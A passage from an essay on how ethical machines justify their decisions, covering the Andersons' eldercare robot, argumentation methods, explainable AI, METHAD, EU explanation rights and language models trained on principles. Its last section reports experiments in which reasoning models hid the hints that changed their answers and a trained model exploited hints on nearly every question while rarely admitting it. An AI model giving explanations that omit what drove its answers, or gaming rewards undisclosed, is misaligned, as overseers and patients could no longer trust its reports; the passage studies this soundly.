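To remedy this, the Andersons and Liao, a researcher at Zhejiang University, proposed formal argumentation, which represents reasons as arguments that attack one another. Each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument in its favour, which assumes that the action's ethical consequences are acceptable. If a clause ranks warning the patient above charging the battery, the clause and the consequences of warning together form an argument that attacks the case for charging. An argument is accepted if it has no attackers, and otherwise only if accepted arguments defeat them all.

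Liao and colleagues proved that this method can justify exactly the actions that the agent's ranking can put first. The method also uses the same scores and clauses as the ranking, so its explanations are much more likely to be faithful than explanations based on a principle that an engineer attaches to a neural network afterwards.

In their main example, S1, the robot has reminded a patient to take her medication, she has refused, and the battery is full. The highest-ranked action is to warn her that the robot will notify the overseer. The table compares this action with charging and gives the bounds in u7, the clause they cite as deciding between the two.

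| Duty | Warn | Charge | Differential | Lower bound in u7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

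Every differential meets its bound, so warning is preferable. Liao and colleagues explain that satisfying the duty to minimise harm by 1, even while violating autonomy by 1, is preferable to satisfying the duty to maintain readiness by 1. The duty to do good does not affect the choice because both actions violate it equally. In plain words, the robot could tell the patient that protecting her from harm matters more than charging its battery and is worth putting some pressure on her.

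This explanation is better than none, and it answers a question a patient might ask, namely why the robot did one thing and not another. But it leaves out charging's score of −1 on harm, which is half of the differential, so it misses what may be the robot's best reason, that going off to charge would leave the patient at risk.

The sentence also wrongly implies that the robot weighed a small violation of autonomy against the harm. The lowest possible differential is −4, so u7 would apply however much a warning violated her autonomy. She also can't learn from the explanation why charging a full battery scores +1 on readiness. That score comes from the decision tree, and MedEthEx had much the same problem with unexplained scores.

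Liao and colleagues also applied argumentation to the robot's perceptions. In their second example, the sensors report that the battery is abnormal, and that it is both low and fully charged. The method accepts "low battery" and rejects "fully charged", because the only argument against a low battery assumes that the battery is working normally. The robot could therefore explain which facts it accepted as well as how it acted on them.

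The same example contains a conflict like the one in the driving principle. With a low battery, charging scores 3 higher on readiness than going to wait for a task and 2 lower on doing good to the patient. Charging is therefore preferable under clause u9, and going to wait is preferable under clause u4. Liao and colleagues seem to have missed this, since they treat the rules for ranking actions as unchanged from the first example. The conflict doesn't affect the robot's choice, because warning is preferable to both actions. Liao and colleagues do have a rule that when each action beats the other by a different clause, neither is preferable and there is no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. Under that rule, the car in the driving example would have no ethical justification for choosing to avoid the pedestrian.

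Liao and colleagues left linking the principle to its cases for future work. GenEth already recorded which clause covered each training case, so the information was available at the design stage. But the robot's explanations cited only the clause, not the cases behind it, so they still lacked the second layer of justification that the Andersons had described.

### Reasons for the principle itself

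Even if the robot could cite its cases, Hooker and Kim's doubts about the ethicists' intuitions would remain, because an intuition is not an argument.

Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so an action can be written as a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, do this." The rule is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone in his position stole watches, shops would lock them up and he could no longer get away with it. A machine could explain its action by citing the rule behind it.

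Hooker and Kim also require the rule to state the agent's reasons in their most general form. In their example, an ambulance driver uses his siren because he is late to meet his boss. If he would also use it when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time, and a rule that mentions only the boss would misdescribe it. This requirement is useful for keeping explanations faithful to the agent's reasons, and the Andersons had no close equivalent.

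With this approach, a machine can give one more answer than it could with a learned principle. But a human programmer still has to identify the rules and judge what it is rational to believe about them, so the machine would be citing a rule that someone else had ethically justified. Some patients will also find it easier to agree about a particular case than about whether a set of reasons is rationally consistent.

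The Andersons answered worries about intuition mainly by appealing to consensus. They argued that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another, and repeated that machines should leave alone the questions on which ethicists disagree. GenEth can help with disagreements by showing whether ethicists differ over which features are relevant, how strongly they are present or how much weight they deserve. This is a good reason to expect fewer disputes, but it doesn't justify relying on intuition.

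Liao and colleagues gave a different reply to researchers who use formal logic to guide machines, such as Hooker and Kim. These researchers see the transparency of deductive reasoning as an advantage, but Liao and colleagues wrote that a deductive trace will be transparent to some people and "forever remain opaque to others". They thought argumentation might work better. They are surely right about deductive traces, but they were objecting to how a machine presents its reasons, while Hooker and Kim complained that the Andersons' principles lacked reasons to present. A diagram of arguments attacking one another would probably puzzle most patients too. With either approach, someone has to turn the formal result into ordinary language, and neither paper reports trying the results on patients.

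## The argument in the debates on explainable and accountable AI, 2016 to 2026

While the Andersons were building principles that people could read, most of AI moved to deep neural networks, which are unreadable because they compute their answers from millions of numbers, none of which stands for anything as recognisable as a duty. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, and a large research field grew up around giving people reasons for what such networks do.

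### Readable models and opaque ones

Researchers can explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that imitates it, or they can use a model that people can read in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against imitations when the stakes are high. If an imitation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases, and someone who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of them.

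Even an imitation that gives nearly all the same answers as the original model may reach them differently. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could predict fairly well from race alone. A prisoner given the imitation's explanation would then be wrongly told that the model predicted his arrest because he was black. The principle that an engineer might attach to Guarini's network has the same fault.

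The Andersons' principles closely fit Rudin's description of a readable model, although she was writing about criminal justice and healthcare rather than machine ethics. Each principle has a few clauses about a few named duties, and the system computes with those clauses. Rudin also suggests that readable models could use case-based reasoning in complex domains, which is roughly what the Andersons wanted when they proposed citing cases as well as clauses.

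Cynthia Rudin denies that a readable model must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. Three simple rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 inputs. The duty scores that Anderson's principle uses are also meaningful features, but a robot has to get them from images and speech, where deep learning has a large advantage. A future EthEl might therefore apply a readable principle to scores produced by a model that people can't interpret. It could explain why a fully autonomous refusal should be accepted, but not why it had classified a particular refusal as fully autonomous.

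Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, connect explainable AI with machine ethics and discuss the Andersons' healthcare work. They point out that people use moral reasons to challenge each other, change their minds and demand apologies. A machine that could give its reasons would fit into this practice better, provided its explanations reflect, at least to some degree, how it reached its decisions and are not "just-so" stories.

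Cave and colleagues also suggest that reasons matter most when no simple outcome measure can show whether a system chose well. If a system only recommends patients for one cancer treatment, a hospital can check whether fewer patients die or suffer complications, and it can trust the system without hearing any reasons. A system that manages every treatment decision in the hospital has to choose which groups of patients come first, and the hospital cannot check that choice in the same way. This distinction improves on the 2007 argument, which treated the need for justification as much the same for all ethically significant decisions.

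In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) proposed that a machine's explanations could be based on its moral constraints, and suggested argument-based decision making as one way to do this. The Andersons and Liao had already worked out a version for their eldercare robot, so the idea is further along than he implies.

### Why a readable rule still needs defending

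Reading a rule is only the first step towards judging it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two problems that people often confuse. They call a model inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people understand the rules but can't see why those should be the rules.

One of their examples is a model for predicting complications from pneumonia, which had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something has gone wrong. The asthmatic patients in the data had gone to hospital earlier and received faster treatment, which made their risk look lower than it was. If the model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead, a doctor could read that rule just as easily and still not know whether to keep it.

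Like the asthma rule, the lane clause in GenEth's driving principle can be seen to be wrong by a reader who thinks of the pedestrian. Other parts of the Andersons' principles are harder to judge. In MedEthEx, when a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, a harm differential of 1 is enough to justify challenging it, while a benefit differential has to reach 3. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Susan Anderson observed that this supports Ross's view that avoiding harm should carry more weight than doing good. Ross's view in turn gives the principle some support that doesn't come from the training cases, but only for the direction of the difference. A patient could still ask why the bounds are 1 and 3.

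Selbst and Barocas propose documentation as a remedy when intuition can't settle whether a rule is reasonable. Developers can show how they arrived at the rule, which alternatives they rejected and what constrained their choices. GenEth's record of its training cases provides some of this documentation. A fuller record would also explain the scores, including why an ethicist counted relief from a virus's symptoms as a benefit rather than as the prevention of harm.

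They are less impressed by explanations that tell people only what would have changed the result. Such an explanation helps someone get a better outcome next time, but it does not justify the rule. MedEthEx could easily produce one: "If you had understood your diagnosis, the advice would have been to accept your refusal." This might be very useful to the patient, but it would not show that the advice was right.

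### The Andersons' view in 2021

By 2021 the Andersons' main worry about opaque systems was whether anyone could guarantee their behaviour. Michael Anderson told interviewers that deep learning produces systems "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data". He found it hard to see how anyone could ever guarantee that such systems would behave ethically, and doubted that people would accept them without that guarantee.

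This objection differs from the one in 2007, since a machine could behave perfectly and still be unable to give a reason. The two are related, because an inspector can check a readable principle and a patient can hear it as an explanation. Such a principle isn't a guarantee, though, as the lane clause shows.

In the interview, Michael Anderson said that a utilitarian might recognise only one ethically relevant feature, net good, but that more features may be needed to show the reasoning behind a decision. On this view, one reason to have seven duties is that they make better explanations. Susan Anderson said that all of a machine's actions, however trivial, should fall under its learned principle, because there are always better and worse things to do. A machine built this way would have a reason for nearly everything it did. The exception is a close conflict, where Michael Anderson would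 let the machine choose either action when time runs out. It could then explain why both actions were acceptable, but not why it picked one.

### Whether machines need principles at all

All of this assumes that machines should be making ethical decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the technology ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such machines and found none of them good enough. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

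They argue that a machine can work in an ethically serious setting without having an ethical role. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. If a machine might hurt someone, its designers can add safety features or limit where people use it. Lifts, for instance, have sensors that stop the doors closing on passengers without any ethical reasoning by the machine.

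The Andersons answered in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They repeated that people should keep making the decisions where the ethics is disputed, but denied that ethics is only about preventing harm. They argued that a robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a car. They also argued that there are too few carers, so an eldercare robot may be helping someone who would otherwise have no trained person to help them.

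These are fair points, but the 2007 argument gives the Andersons a better reply. The reasons van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject do not include the need to justify decisions to the people affected. They come close to endorsing it when they write that developers who want the public to trust an algorithm must make its workings transparent and open to scrutiny. They also think it inconsistent to call robots too complex to predict and then ask people to trust them. A readable principle helps with both demands. Designers may not foresee every situation an eldercare robot will meet, but anyone can inspect the principle it will apply there.

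This reply works only for machines that face conflicts between duties. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the 2019 responses, thought that the healthcare robots of the time could follow simple rules linking facts to actions, while only the programmers used the ethical principles behind those rules. In that case, the programmers could also justify the robots' actions. The value-driven agent, which has seven duties, is a much better example for the Andersons than a machine that only dispenses pills at a set time.

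The roboticist Alan Winfield called the proposed moratorium premature because explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. For the same reason, nobody knew from experience whether people wanted such machines to justify themselves, or found it helpful when they did.

### METHAD, a second adviser for hospitals

MedEthEx handled only one dilemma. *METHAD*, a 2022 paper by Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes a program meant to cover many more. The program advises on whether to go ahead with a medical intervention, and it weighs the same three duties as MedEthEx.

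METHAD uses a fuzzy cognitive map rather than learned rules. The map is a network in which people have given every node a meaning, such as "autonomy" or "the patient can make this decision". Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The user answers questions about the patient, and the nodes pass values to one another until the values settle. The result is a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

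The team found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that come closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and slightly alters them over many generations. The 69 cases came mostly from published collections. Where a collection gave no answer, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would probably decide. METHAD agreed with the human answers in 92% of the cases it trained on and 75% of the cases it had not trained on.

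METHAD got about one new case in four wrong. MedEthEx had made no such errors, but its test cases were variations on a single dilemma. METHAD's task was much harder, and its cases included children, patients with limited capacity to decide, and treatments that were unlikely to help.

One of METHAD's early weaknesses was the dilemma that MedEthEx had been built for. When fully competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, METHAD's scores for treating them anyway were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many training cases paired a large benefit and few side effects with treatment, and the program had not learned that autonomy can override these. The team reduced the error by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx could not have made this mistake about a patient it scored as fully autonomous, because its first clause ignores harm and benefit.

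METHAD's advice can be explained up to a point. Meier and colleagues trace its recommendation for a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. The recommendation first moves sharply towards intervening because of the medical benefit, then moves back as the patient's capacity to decide takes effect, and ends up against intervening. A doctor could tell the patient, "This treatment would help you a great deal, but you are able to decide for yourself and you have said no." That explanation would be faithful because both factors changed the recommendation.

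METHAD has no general statement of when capacity outweighs benefit. That depends on dozens of weights and how they interact. If the patient's sister asks whether an even greater benefit would have changed the advice, someone has to enter new values and run the program again. With MedEthEx, they can read the clause and tell her that it would not.

### What European law requires

METHAD and MedEthEx both leave the decision to a human. When a machine decides, European law gives people some rights to an explanation and makes the organisation that uses the machine responsible for providing it. This fits the Andersons' view, given in the 2019 responses by Poulsen and colleagues, that the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should ultimately fall on its designers and builders.

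The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to a court or authority, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

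The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made, so citing an ethical principle that played no part in it would not satisfy the court. However, the court used "principles" to mean the working rules of the credit check, whether or not they were ethical. If a system like MedEthEx made automated decisions covered by the GDPR, citing its autonomy clause would help explain them, but the patient would also need to know which of his answers led to his autonomy score.

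Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that organisations make using certain high-risk AI systems, including some for credit, employment and public services. The right covers people whom a decision significantly affects and who believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation to explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

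A cited clause could be one of the "main elements" of a decision, but the organisation would still have to explain what the system contributed and what its staff did. Many of the Andersons' examples would probably fall outside both laws, since a medication reminder has much less serious effects than losing a job or a loan.

Neither right requires an organisation to prove that its decision was ethical. A lender could comply with both by accurately explaining a harsh and foolish rule. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might still forbid the rule, and the explanation could help the applicant show that they do. But Anderson wanted the machine to give people reasons they could accept, which is more than the understandable explanation these rights guarantee.

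### Language models that cite principles

In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that deep learning had much to offer ethics, because it needs huge amounts of data and ethical data is scarce. Language models have since made this doubt outdated. They learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it containing moral argument, and can cite a principle for almost any decision in much better English than the Andersons' systems produced.

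Some developers also train models on written principles. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe one method in *Deliberative Alignment*. They give a model a request with the relevant safety policy, and it writes out reasoning that refers to the policy before it answers. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results. The researchers then train on the best examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall it. In a later stage, they reward good answers but hide the reasoning from the grader, to avoid encouraging reasoning that merely looks good.

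Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind most of its guidance. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, but mostly relies on Claude to weigh considerations using good judgment. It is closer to Ross's theory than to the Andersons' work in that it lists many considerations without setting bounds for when one outweighs another.

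Principles can also come from verdicts, as in GenEth. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) starts with data in which people chose the better of two answers. A language model suggests principles that might account for the choices. The method then groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps the best predictors. The resulting short list in plain English is easier to read than a set of duty differentials. But the people who made the choices may have had different reasons, and another list might predict the choices equally well. The list also doesn't show how a model trained on the same choices reaches its answers.

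A model that has learned its principles from a document can write out its reasoning as it goes, but this may not avoid the problem, because the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. On average, reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that included it.

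In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings, rewarding it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both models are old, and the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. The questions were not ethical dilemmas, and a model may reveal more of its reasoning on problems it can't solve without writing out the steps. Still, the experiments show that a model can give a detailed, plausible explanation that omits what changed its answer. If a care robot running on such a model told a patient that it had notified her doctor out of concern for her safety, the real cause might have been a phrase in the doctor's instructions.

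A fluent justification is risky as well as helpful. Cave and colleagues warned in 2018 that people could use machines that give convincing ethical explanations to win acceptance for unethical behaviour. A patient is more likely to question a justification that reads "autonomy differential at least 3" than a warm, well-written paragraph about respecting her choices.

With the Andersons' systems, someone can check directly whether a principle produced an action. MedEthEx advises accepting the decision of the man who refuses antibiotics on religious grounds. Without its first clause, MedEthEx would rank neither action above the other, so that clause alone produced the advice. A developer can also remove a principle from a language model's instructions, or retrain the model without it, and count how often the answers change. That would measure the principle's influence over many answers, but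 would not establish whether the principle was the reason for the answer a particular patient received.
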